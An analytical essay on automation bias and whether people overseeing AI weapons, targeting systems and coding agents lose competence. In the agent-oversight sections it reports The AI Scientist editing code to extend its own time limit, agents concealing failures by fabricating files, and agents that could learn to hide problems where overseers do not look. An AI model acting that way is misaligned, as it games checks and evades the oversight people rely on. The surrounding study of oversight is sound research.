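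The study shows how readily people credit a machine with competence, but it provides little evidence of how well they verify a claim when they can. It also had no human adviser for comparison, and people might have deferred just as often to a confident stranger. The robot's appearance mattered little. Its physical presence made no difference, and even a plain machine that answered through a text box led people to reverse 65% of their identifications.

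People were less willing to switch from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian", which suggests that they took the simulated killing seriously. Holbrook and colleagues infer that bad advice to kill may sway people less than bad advice to hold fire. They acknowledge that the task was not especially stressful and did not resemble real military targeting. They call for tests with people with relevant expertise.

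### Does knowing about AI help?

Participants could check the advice more easily in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). The researchers surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. The task was to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant had ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

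Horowitz and Kahn tested for automation bias, which means following a machine's output against the available evidence or missing what the machine did not flag. They expected it to be worst among people who knew a little about AI, because beginners often overestimate what they know. They scored participants on their knowledge of AI, their experience with it and how much they had heard about it. After advice from the AI, the predicted chance of switching was 20% for people with the lowest scores, 25% at its peak in the middle of the range and 16% for people with the highest scores.

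This fits the theory, but switching is not the same as automation bias. The advice was often right, and the curve includes good switches as well as bad ones, so people with the highest scores may have resisted bad advice or ignored good advice. There were also few real experts, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

On average, participants got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. People who perform that poorly lose little accuracy by following random advice. Horowitz and Kahn defended using civilians by arguing that military personnel would have no particular advantage at identifying the aircraft, and that low-ranking personnel would do such a job in practice.

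### Cadets do better

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) casts doubt on that assumption. In May 2025, the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where anyone could check the AI's advice by looking at the aircraft. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and civilians did so in 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right, so nobody could make this error. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

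The researchers suggest that training may explain the gap between cadets and civilians, but the study can't establish this. Neither knowledge of AI nor skill in the practice rounds had a significant effect in their statistical model, so neither obviously accounts for the gap. The civilians came from nine countries and had taken the survey three years earlier, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. Cadets also switched less often in general, and stubbornness alone protects against bad advice. But they weren't only being stubborn, because they switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested.

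The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, but much of this "rejection" was probably agreement. The researchers counted participants as following advice only if they switched their answer. About half of the advice was correct, so 45% of all rounds is roughly nine in ten of the rounds with correct advice. In most of those rounds, the cadets would have given the right answer before the AI agreed with them, so they had no reason to switch.

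The participants in these experiments had only just met their adviser. The 62 US military cadets in *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) had worked with theirs for three months in a command-and-control simulation. The adviser was a robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. The cadets then faced a hypothetical war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives, with five options ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. Sacrificing all the civilians would cause the fewest deaths overall.

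After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 of the 62 changed their choice. The robot and human advisers were almost equally persuasive, at 49% and 48%. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again. About half of the 30 ended up with their original choice.

This is a reason not to blame machines in particular for people's deference. Some cadets might also have changed their minds without any advice, just because someone asked them to think again, and the study had no group to test that. The study also can't show whether three months with an adviser made anyone's judgement worse, because the researchers recorded the cadets' first choices only at the end of that period.

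Cadets resemble the people who approve real targets more than online volunteers do, but they have not spent years approving targets. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with sergeants and with officers later in their careers. Their study tested only whether people accept a wrong recommendation, but in a war an overseer may also have to notice something the software did not flag.

### Lavender

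The best-known reports of people failing to check a machine's targets come from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* reported that a system called Lavender had identified suspected members of Hamas and other armed groups for the Israeli army to bomb. The magazine's sources said that officers spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving it, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites *+972* as reporting that officers often served as a "rubber stamp" although the system was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

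The army rejected this account. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said its rules required analysts to verify independently that each target was lawful. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. They cite later reporting by the *Washington Post* and say the problem was how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were prepared to accept.

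If the 10% figure is about right, Lavender was not reliable enough for its overseers to reasonably defer to it. Suppose an officer finds something that is 20 times more likely if the target is a civilian than if he is a fighter, like the odd airspeed in the earlier example. The chance that the proposal is wrong then rises from 10% to 69%, so the officer should clearly stop. But an officer with 20 seconds has little chance of finding such evidence, and confirming that the target is a man is almost no evidence that he is a fighter.

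According to *+972*, the officers lacked time and had orders to make a nearly useless check. Kahn and colleagues prefer a different account, in which the officers may have checked properly against a standard that let too many doubtful targets through. In both accounts, commanders made the main decisions. Neither is evidence that officers had lost the habit of asking who was in the building, though that might also have happened.

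### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Military Times reports at least 168 dead, citing UN and Iranian officials, while Hindustan Times cites a finding that the strike killed 123 children.

That finding comes from an internal Pentagon investigation, which officials described to Bloomberg in September 2026. The Pentagon had not published the investigation when The New Indian Express summarised Bloomberg's report later that month, so the public had only the officials' account. According to them, the strike was the last in a series of failures that began years earlier.

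The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. According to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Military Times, a wall separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images also showed separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. The school had its own website, but the main American intelligence database used for targeting still listed the site as a military facility.

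An intelligence analyst reportedly noticed some of these changes as early as 2019. The analyst recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the targeting database, so the old classification stayed in place.

Negotiations with Iran collapsed in early 2026, shortly before the operation, and the Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault. Military staff had a few days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets, which would normally have taken much longer. The proposal to hit the site in Minab went through intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting specialists, lawyers and commanders. Their confidence that it was a military site stayed high throughout.

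US Central Command, which ran the operation, had also cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site.

The staff were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence and helps planners choose and rank targets. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff had relied on it too heavily and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that neither the data in the system nor the job of spotting flaws in the intelligence was its responsibility, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error.

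Both claims could be true, since Palantir may never have promised that Maven would find stale records, and staff may have assumed that it did. According to a source cited by Bloomberg, the company later built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target, which suggests that Maven had not done this well enough before. The Patriot crews of 2003 also wrongly believed that their machine would not confuse aircraft with missiles. It isn't clear whether the staff in 2026 had seen Maven catch old data before or just assumed it would.

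Earlier, in March, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who instead blamed human analysts. They said the compound had probably been on a list of targets that Central Command had compiled over decades. Reviewers would have looked at it again in the last day or two before the strike, but they would have had little reason to doubt it without comparing old and new images. Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because even an internet search could have revealed the school.

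The March account explains how the error got into the database, and the September one adds a reason why nobody removed it. If the site came from an old list, Maven may not have found the target. The New Indian Express notes that no available reporting shows an AI system deciding to attack the school. If Maven didn't find the target, the staff's mistake was mainly to assume that the machine had already checked a target proposed by people, rather than to accept one proposed by the machine.

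Having several reviewers may have made them more confident without making the process much safer. If each of five reviewers has an even chance of catching a wrong target and they investigate independently, all five will miss it about 3% of the time. If they all rely on the same database entry, they will tend to miss it together, and in the extreme case five reviewers are no better than one. Each may also feel more confident because the others have approved. Another reviewer would help such a process only if they looked at different evidence.

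Little in this record points to lost skill. The analyst in 2019 saw that the site had changed, but the organisation failed to use that finding. The reviewers in 2026 may have been equally capable. One could test this by giving similar staff up-to-date images and enough time, and seeing whether they spotted the school.

### Volume and speed

Militaries buy these systems in large part for their speed, which makes it hard to protect time for checking targets. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the invasion of Iraq. Far fewer people therefore handle the intelligence and might notice that something is wrong with it.

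AI may also change how people give final approval for a strike. According to Military Times, Maven uses Anthropic's AI model Claude to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike. A lawyer who receives a finished justification may look for flaws in it instead of working out independently whether the strike is lawful. Albergotti describes a more limited role for Claude, scanning and summarising documents, so it is uncertain how much of the legal work Claude does. Even a summary can affect the review if it leaves out a detail that would have made someone suspicious.

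An opinion article in The Cipher Brief describes the same pressure in Ukraine, where a system called Avengers can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera footage. People still validate the targets and decide which are worth attacking. The article raises the question of at what point exhausted staff begin approving proposals they can't meaningfully evaluate.

Twelve thousand targets a week is one every 50 seconds, day and night, which is too many for one person to check. But at five minutes each, reviewing them all would take 1,000 hours a week, or full-time work for about 25 people. It would take fewer hours if staff reviewed only the targets they meant to attack. An army that can afford millions of drones can probably afford these reviewers. So a shortage of time for checking may be due more to decisions about staff and schedules than to limits of human ability, at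 least for targets that will still be there in an hour.

The same article describes Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor drone designed to destroy Russian drones without a person approving each interception. The article argues that in a mass attack, waiting for approval could lead to more deaths than letting the interceptors act under rules that people set in advance. That seems right when the targets are drones with nobody aboard, but it is a weak argument for reviewing buildings quickly, because a building that has been on a target list for years can usually wait another day.

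Commanders had a military reason to hit many Iranian sites at once, since they would lose surprise after the first strikes. But that reason didn't require them to include every site, and planners could have left out those whose records nobody had recently checked.

### An error caught late

In most known cases, nobody stopped the error. In September 2026, CNN reported an exception, in which the US military had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the war with Iran. According to Keating's summary of the report, an analyst using AI had misidentified the ship's cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. Military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the error. One of CNN's sources thought the incident had nearly started a war.

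Keating calls this a textbook example of automation bias, but says no outsider knows how the analyst used the AI or how the error was discovered. The software may have invented the cargo, or the analyst may have misread an accurate output. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now studies crises at Stanford University, told him that bad intelligence officers had always failed to question their sources, and that AI makes it easier to be confident while knowing less about where the information came from.

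Someone eventually caught the mistake, so at least one check worked. If that check was an independent source of information, the case would be good evidence for the kind of review that the Minab strike lacked. The case is much less reassuring if someone noticed the mistake by chance.

### What happened when Maven reached Somalia?

Individual disasters can't show whether targeting software makes civilian deaths more or less common. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examines this question in the American campaign in Somalia. It uses a book by the journalist Katrina Manson to date the arrival of Maven's image-recognition software at an airbase there to December 2017. The investigation reports that civilian harm increased as AI was introduced and finds no evidence that the software reduced it.

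The timing suggests that Maven may have caused the increase, but doesn't prove it. The number of American strikes that used Maven remains classified, so outsiders can't compare strikes with and without it. They can only compare harm before and after the software arrived, and other things were changing too. In March 2017 President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and the number of strikes rose sharply that year. More strikes or looser rules could have increased civilian deaths even if the software had made each strike more accurate.

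The investigation is more convincing when it questions the claim that AI has made strikes safer. Armed forces that claim to have reduced civilian harm hold the records that could show it. A useful test would compare civilians killed per strike with and without the software, for similar targets under the same rules.

Shabibi also describes a case from Syria in which a machine found the target and a person ordered the attack. In October 2019, American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Most surveillance was aimed at the compound. According to Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two of the three men in the vehicle died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. He told NPR that he and his friends were farm labourers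 on their way home from work. The US military rejected his claim that he was a civilian victim, and it never released the results of a second review.

If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle and somebody wrongly judged it to be a threat. Judging the threat was harder than detecting the vehicle, and the commander had to do it in the middle of a raid. A better detector can increase the number of such decisions. Without Maven, nobody would have had to decide about the vehicle, although on another night the same software might have detected a real attacker.

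### Telling lost skill from other causes

An organisation could find out why its reviewers miss errors by testing them on a mix of sound cases and real cases that had gone wrong, changing one condition at a time. If reviewers catch the errors once they have current images, the problem was the data. If they catch them only when given more time, the problem was the schedule. If they see an error but still approve the target, they may fear the consequences of refusing or feel that the decision isn't theirs. Lost skill is the likely explanation only if reviewers have good information, enough time and real freedom to refuse, and still miss errors that they or comparable staff used to catch.

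None of the field cases includes such a test, and in most of them the other causes are enough to explain what happened. This is only weak evidence against lost skill as the cause, because shortages of time and data would also hide a loss of skill. A reviewer with 20 seconds would approve the same wrong target whether or not he could have judged it properly in an hour.

The causes also affect one another. Commanders who believe software is checking the intelligence may think it safe to cut staff and shorten reviews, much as the Army shortened training for Patriot crews. If reviews then stay short for years, new staff never learn to investigate a target thoroughly. Reviewers could eventually lack skill as well as time, and giving them more time would no longer be enough.

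### How well do people do without the machine?

People make serious targeting errors without AI. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded.

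Like the reviewers of the Minab target, Ramos had several sources that agreed but were all wrong. He thinks AI that combined sensor data and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still argues against letting a machine make such a decision in close combat, where the decision may depend on working out what someone intends. His story is one officer's recollection, but it suggests that human judgement could be unreliable before software was involved.

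Military Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which human analysts correctly identified 84% of objects and Maven about 60%. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Military Times gives no matching figure for people, who would presumably also do worse in those conditions.

At those rates, an analyst who always accepted Maven's answer would be right 60% of the time instead of 84%, so checking was well worth the effort. The figures are more than two years old, and the software has probably improved. They also don't account for speed. Software that identifies 60% of the objects in 100,000 images may be more useful than an analyst who identifies 84% of those in 100, if someone checks the software's findings before anyone acts on them.

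A machine's confidence may be a poor guide to which of its proposals need checking. In 2021 an American general said an experimental Air Force targeting system was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while rating its confidence at 90%. He blamed the training data. An overseer who saved time by reviewing only low-confidence proposals would have missed most of the system's errors.

The fairest comparison would give people with and without the software the same targets and the same amount of time, and count both the civilians they wrongly approve as targets and the real threats they miss. Even a favourable result would not settle whether the software saves civilian lives, because it also lets armed forces attack more targets. If 2% of 100 human-selected targets are wrong, and software and its reviewers halve that error rate but produce 1,000 targets, the number of wrongful strikes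 rises from two to ten.

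## Are the people who oversee AI agents losing competence?

An officer who approves a target judges one proposal at a time, but someone who oversees an AI agent may have to judge a long chain of actions, usually while relying on the same agent to get their own work done. Most of the evidence about how well people do this comes from programmers, whose wrong approvals usually result in a broken program rather than a death. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls (uses of outside software, such as a search or a command) that agents make through Anthropic's public interface.

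### What overseeing an agent involves

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) divides agent oversight into three practices. Steering happens before the run, when the user explains the task, sets limits and decides what the agent may access. Monitoring happens during the run and often includes approving individual steps while the agent waits. Auditing happens afterwards, when someone reconstructs what the agent did and decides whether to accept the result.

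A user who approves an AI agent's steps is in the loop, and one who monitors the agent without approving its steps is on the loop. Auditing the agent's work afterward is too late to prevent a file deletion, but it can stop people from relying on a wrong analysis.

Users of agents hand over more than a missile crew does. When Patriot fires automatically, its crew knows in advance what kind of action it will take. An agent also chooses the method, so its users delegate discretion as well as action, as Passi and Singh describe it. Their example is The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. When its experiments ran over a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. An overseer who checked only whether an experiment had finished would have missed this.

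Checking how AI agents did a task can take longer than doing the task. In one test that Passi and Singh cite, researchers asked Magentic-One, a team of five specialised agents, which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. A person with a list of birthplaces and a map might find the answer sooner.

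### Fieldwork in a biology laboratory

Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists were testing agents on ordinary research tasks. The agents included two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The team examined the agents' output and logs after each run rather than watching them continuously.

One task used data on how fast fruit flies moved while a small light turned on and off. The agent had to compute averages for each fly and then average across the group. Its final figures fell within the range the team had set as correct. But the team reviewed the agent's work and found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. By luck, that fly's speeds were close to the group's average. The field notes describe the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

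Another task was to label whether a walking fly's leg was on the ground or in the air at each moment. The programming language Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB numbers it 1. An agent that moves data between them without correcting for this shifts every label by one video frame, but the code still runs and the graph still looks plausible. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, had a quick check for this kind of analysis. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. This catches gross mistakes, but the plot can still look right when the labels are off by one frame.

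Recognizing the problem with using a single fly required knowing that the variation between flies mattered, and suspecting the shifted labels would require knowing how counting works in the two languages. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, people could lose such knowledge, or never gain it, once agents do the analyses.

More detailed instructions would prevent some of these errors, but the user needs the same knowledge to write them. The team debated how much detail to include. In one small experiment the agent did slightly worse with a sparse prompt, but scientists who wrote a detailed one risked giving it the solution. Writing detailed prompts might better preserve scientists' skills, because they still have to work out the method.

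The fieldwork did not measure changes in skill. The team's job was to find the agents' mistakes, so its members probably checked more carefully than a scientist who only wanted an answer would. Passi and Singh think users may learn where failures are likely by dealing with partly failed runs. This would be reskilling, but they do not present it as a finding.

### The claim that oversight degrades the overseer

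Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further. Mitchell and Ghosh work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Passi at the research institute Data & Society. They sum up their position as "oversight degrades the overseer", and extend Bainbridge's argument about industrial plants to agents in four steps:

1. People who delegate work to AI have fewer occasions to look for evidence, doubt a claim or work something out, so their critical skills weaken.
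2. They judge the agent's work by shortcuts, such as trusting its plan as an accurate account of what it will do, or assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.
3. Because the agent rarely needs help, they become passive and lose track of what it is doing.
4. If developers count approvals as successes and train on them, the agent may learn to produce work that is easy to approve instead of work that is right.

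The evidence that overseers' skills weaken is limited. Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* takes its clearest measured loss from an observational study of doctors who routinely used AI in colonoscopies. Their detection rate for precancerous lesions when working without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. It also cites a study that found less brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The article calls this initial evidence, which is fair, since brain activity during writing is very different from the ability to spot an agent's error.

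The account of shortcuts comes from research on experienced developers who use coding agents. This research is useful evidence of how those developers work now, but it does not show that they used to check more carefully. Some of the complaints about how hard it is to stay alert come from personal blogs and an anonymous Reddit post.

As Mitchell and colleagues describe them, none of these studies tested whether people who oversee agents get worse at it over time. Much of the research is about people who used AI to do a task, which is different from checking an agent's work. The difference may not matter for a user who delegates everything and barely looks at the result. But someone who checks an agent thoroughly is still practising judgement and might even improve. So Mitchell and colleagues have a plausible hypothesis about oversight under poor conditions, but they have not shown that oversight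 itself makes people less competent.

The training loop in the fourth step is the most original part of the argument and the least tested. They present it as a potential problem and identify no system in which it has happened. The loop doesn't require overseers to lose skill, because a tired expert who approves too quickly sends the same training signal as a novice who cannot judge the work. They add that an agent able to predict what its overseer will not inspect could confine its problems to those places. They cite research that found agents concealing failures, for instance by fabricating files.

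Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that users will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They also think agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. Keeping track of a running plan does seem harder than judging a document. But whether people adapt too slowly depends on how they behave over months of use, and Anthropic has published some data on that.

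### How users change with experience

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed millions of interactions with Anthropic's models, including many in Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code required users to approve each action by default, but they could turn on automatic approval. According to jc-aiwiki's notes on the study, use of full automatic approval rose from about 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with at least 750. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose, from 5% at around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users.

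People who oversee AI agents appear to be reskilling. New users check every step, while experienced users let routine steps pass and intervene when they see a reason to. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users interrupt more often during complex tasks and when something seems unusual, which would mean they direct their attention better.

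These changes have possible explanations other than reskilling. A user who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing, but one who has turned on automatic approval can stop it only by interrupting, so more interruptions might simply replace refusals. People who reach 750 sessions may also have already differed from those who gave up early. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, includes Anthropic's caution that some of the increase in automatic approval may come from users configuring the product to their preferences. Most importantly, these figures count interruptions, not errors caught. Experienced users have reskilled only if they catch more of the agent's errors, or catch as many with less effort.

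The median turn, the time Claude Code worked before it stopped, lasted about 45 seconds, so users seldom had to stay alert through a long run. Only the longest turns grew much, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

Anthropic has since made auto mode the default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and suggests that manual review can become a habit. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A 97% approval rate does not prove that users have stopped paying attention, since most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. If 3% of the actions were bad, users would approve 97% of prompts whether they refused exactly the bad ones or refused 3% at random.

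In auto mode, software screens the agent's actions so the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic says auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure the company tested. Team and enterprise customers who adopted it also produced about 25% more code changes. But Anthropic was assessing its own product, and the customers who adopted auto mode may have differed from those who did not.

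The new default moves users from in the loop to on the loop. It also gives more of the oversight to the people at Anthropic who build and test the screening software. Gaube and colleagues call this kind of work systemic oversight, in which someone watches how a system performs across many tasks and redesigns it when necessary. If the software screens actions better than a tired user does, it should let fewer ordinary errors through. But users who started with manual approval saw each step the agent took, including some mistakes, and people who start in auto mode will skip that stage. They may not miss much if most of the approval prompts were as routine as Anthropic believes.

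### More code than reviewers can read

Programmers also oversee AI when they review its finished work. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, and a colleague normally reviews it before it becomes part of the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies this process at a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within twelve months. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

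By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90% of them to AI. Total pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
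| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The reviewers seem to have kept making an effort, but they had much more code to review. The median reviewer commented on about three requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The total number of changes tripled, and the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. The share of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so the number of such changes grew roughly ninefold.

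Approval without comment isn't always careless, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has nothing to write. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in code quality. They acknowledge that the measure misses defects and maintenance problems. The automated reviewers may have made up for the missing human attention, or the damage may not have appeared yet.

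The study shows that people's attention was spread more thinly, but it does not test whether the reviewers had become less able to find errors. It also covers only one company, which gave its developers AI tools without spending limits.

Public code gives a rough idea of how much people supervise such work at AI developers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses pull requests from 224 organisations, including 1,278 repositories belonging to 179 prominent AI developers. By the end of the period, at least 17% of the requests showed traces of AI. A person other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of the requests without traces, roughly the same as in early 2024. The rate for requests with traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that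 a few prolific people account for much of it.

The rate was far lower, below 30%, for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. But other people had reviewed only about half of this group's requests in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any use of AI, so agents may have worsened an existing lack of review. The laboratories also keep much of their most important code private, so these figures could be a poor guide to how they supervise work on their most advanced models.

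*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted pull requests in open-source projects closed without explicit review. About two-thirds came from contributors who did not own the code they were changing. Projects approved these contributors' AI-assisted changes faster, and with less scrutiny, than those of core members. This is surprising because such contributors usually know the code less well. They may have been given easier tasks, and the paper calls for research on which tasks they receive.

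A whole company can also fail to supervise its agents. OpenAI traced the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to its own agents only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

### Skills that people never acquire

Developers who learned to program before agents existed had the chance to acquire the skills that reviewers need, but newcomers may not. In a 2026 trial, Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned software developers to learn a new programming library (a collection of ready-made code) with or without an AI assistant. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that the 52 participants did not finish significantly faster with AI, and that those who had used it scored 17% lower on a later test without it (p = 0.010). The difference in scores was about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which would place the average developer in the AI group below about 77% of the other group if scores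 followed a bell curve.

According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), screen recordings showed that the developers who engaged with the material while using AI kept more of what they learned than those who delegated the work. But the developers chose how to use it, so the stronger learners may simply have been the ones who engaged.

The same paper describes a trial with the opposite result, in which Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave some of 211 participants access to an assistant and tested them under supervision. Access raised their scores without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. Participants who asked for explanations gained the most, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had the assistant. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants in total, people did better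 while they had AI and about 0.42 standard deviations worse afterwards. The harm was mostly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

So access to AI does not always prevent learning. The trials' results are more consistent on which habits go with poor learning, though none of the trials assigned those habits at random. These habits matter especially for agents, because people use agents mainly to get finished work rather than explanations.

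An overseer's performance with AI can also hide a lack of skill. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, a 2026 study, had participants solve logic puzzles alone, then with AI available, then alone again. In the last phase, those who had asked for AI help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Weaker participants may have been more likely to ask for help, so AI did not necessarily cause the whole difference. Those who asked for help did better with AI than they later did alone, so an organisation that judged them by their results with AI would overestimate how well they could work without it.

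None of these experiments tested whether people could oversee an agent. Shen and Tamkin's trial comes closest, since someone who doesn't understand a library will struggle to review code that uses it. The experiments were also short, and the only follow-up these papers describe came after one week. The experiments show that people can fail to learn something while working with AI, but not whether those people catch up after a year on the job.

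### Skills that people once had

Experienced overseers, by contrast, may lose skills they already had. In surveys and interviews for an Anthropic study of how Claude Code was changing work among its staff, some engineers said they feared losing the coding skills they needed to supervise Claude. They could tell that they were writing less code by hand, but the study did not test whether they had become worse at finding errors.

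Someone who oversees an AI agent could gain one skill while losing another. Claude Code users now average 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic, so they get far more practice at directing an agent than most Patriot operators get at real engagements. They probably get less practice at writing and debugging code themselves. After a year, they might notice sooner that a run is going wrong but take longer to work out why.

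How much the lost practice matters depends on the task. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* proposes asking whether an overseer could still do the job without AI, and claims, without giving data, that in many cases the answer is no. This test is too strict for some work. An editor, for example, can find a flaw in an argument that she could not have written herself. But the test is about right for the fruit-fly data, where the final figures looked correct and only someone who knew how to do the analysis could see what was wrong with it.

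Over more than two years, He and colleagues tracked a decline in attention among people who check agents' work. Only short experiments have measured failure to acquire skills in this group. No comparable study has tested whether experienced overseers lose skills over time, so the evidence that they do comes from self-reports and research in other fields.

To test whether overseers are losing competence, a researcher could ask developers to review a fixed set of flawed code changes without AI, then test them again a year later with equally difficult ones. Records of ordinary reviews could not settle the question, because the agents change too. He et al. single out three Anthropic models released between September 2025 and February 2026, and developers at the company they studied also changed their main coding tool.

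## How far does the military record carry over to AI agents?

The armed forces have much longer experience of oversight, but it is a guide to overseeing AI agents only where the two jobs are alike. The table compares the jobs on eight features. "Worse" means that overseers of agents will probably find it harder to keep or use their competence than military overseers have.

| Feature | Overseers of weapons and targets | Overseers of AI agents | Outlook for agents |
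|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of task | One kind of decision, such as whether to fire at a track | Any work an agent can do on a computer | Worse |
| Time to decide | Seconds in air defence, minutes to days for a planned target | Usually as long as the user allows | Better |
| Visible errors | Rare in real operations | Still fairly common | Better for now |
| Feedback | Slow and often secret | Fast if software can test the work, otherwise poor | Better for testable work |
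| Reversibility | None once a weapon hits | Users can undo most edits, but not leaks of private data | Better |
| Training and discipline | Courses, certification and a chain of command | Often none | Worse for skill, better for freedom to refuse |
| Systems per person | One battery per crew, or 8 to 16 missiles in a simulation | From one agent to a large fleet | Worse |
| Ability to do the task unaided | Partial | Common today, but less so as agents improve | Worse |

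### Time, errors and reversibility

The Tornado shootdown is a poor guide to ordinary work with AI agents, because the Patriot crew had only a few seconds to question the system's label for the aircraft, while someone using an agent can usually leave it waiting for an hour without much harm. Exceptions include high-frequency trading, where Wood and Rebera note that no person is fast enough to intervene.

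The staff who approve planned targets are a closer match. Their experience is less encouraging, because organisations tend to use the time they save to do more work. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which summarises Bloomberg's report, says that staff used to need hours to prepare a list of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of this work to minutes, and the US then struck more than 1,000 targets in a day. A company that uses agents to double its output, like the one He and colleagues studied, can use up its reviewers' time in the same way.

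Agents have a clearer advantage when their actions can be undone. A programmer can restore deleted code from an earlier version, so she can let a doubtful step go ahead to see what happens, which a Patriot operator can't do. But Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents can also make private data public or carry out unauthorised payments, and restoring an earlier version won't make the data private again.

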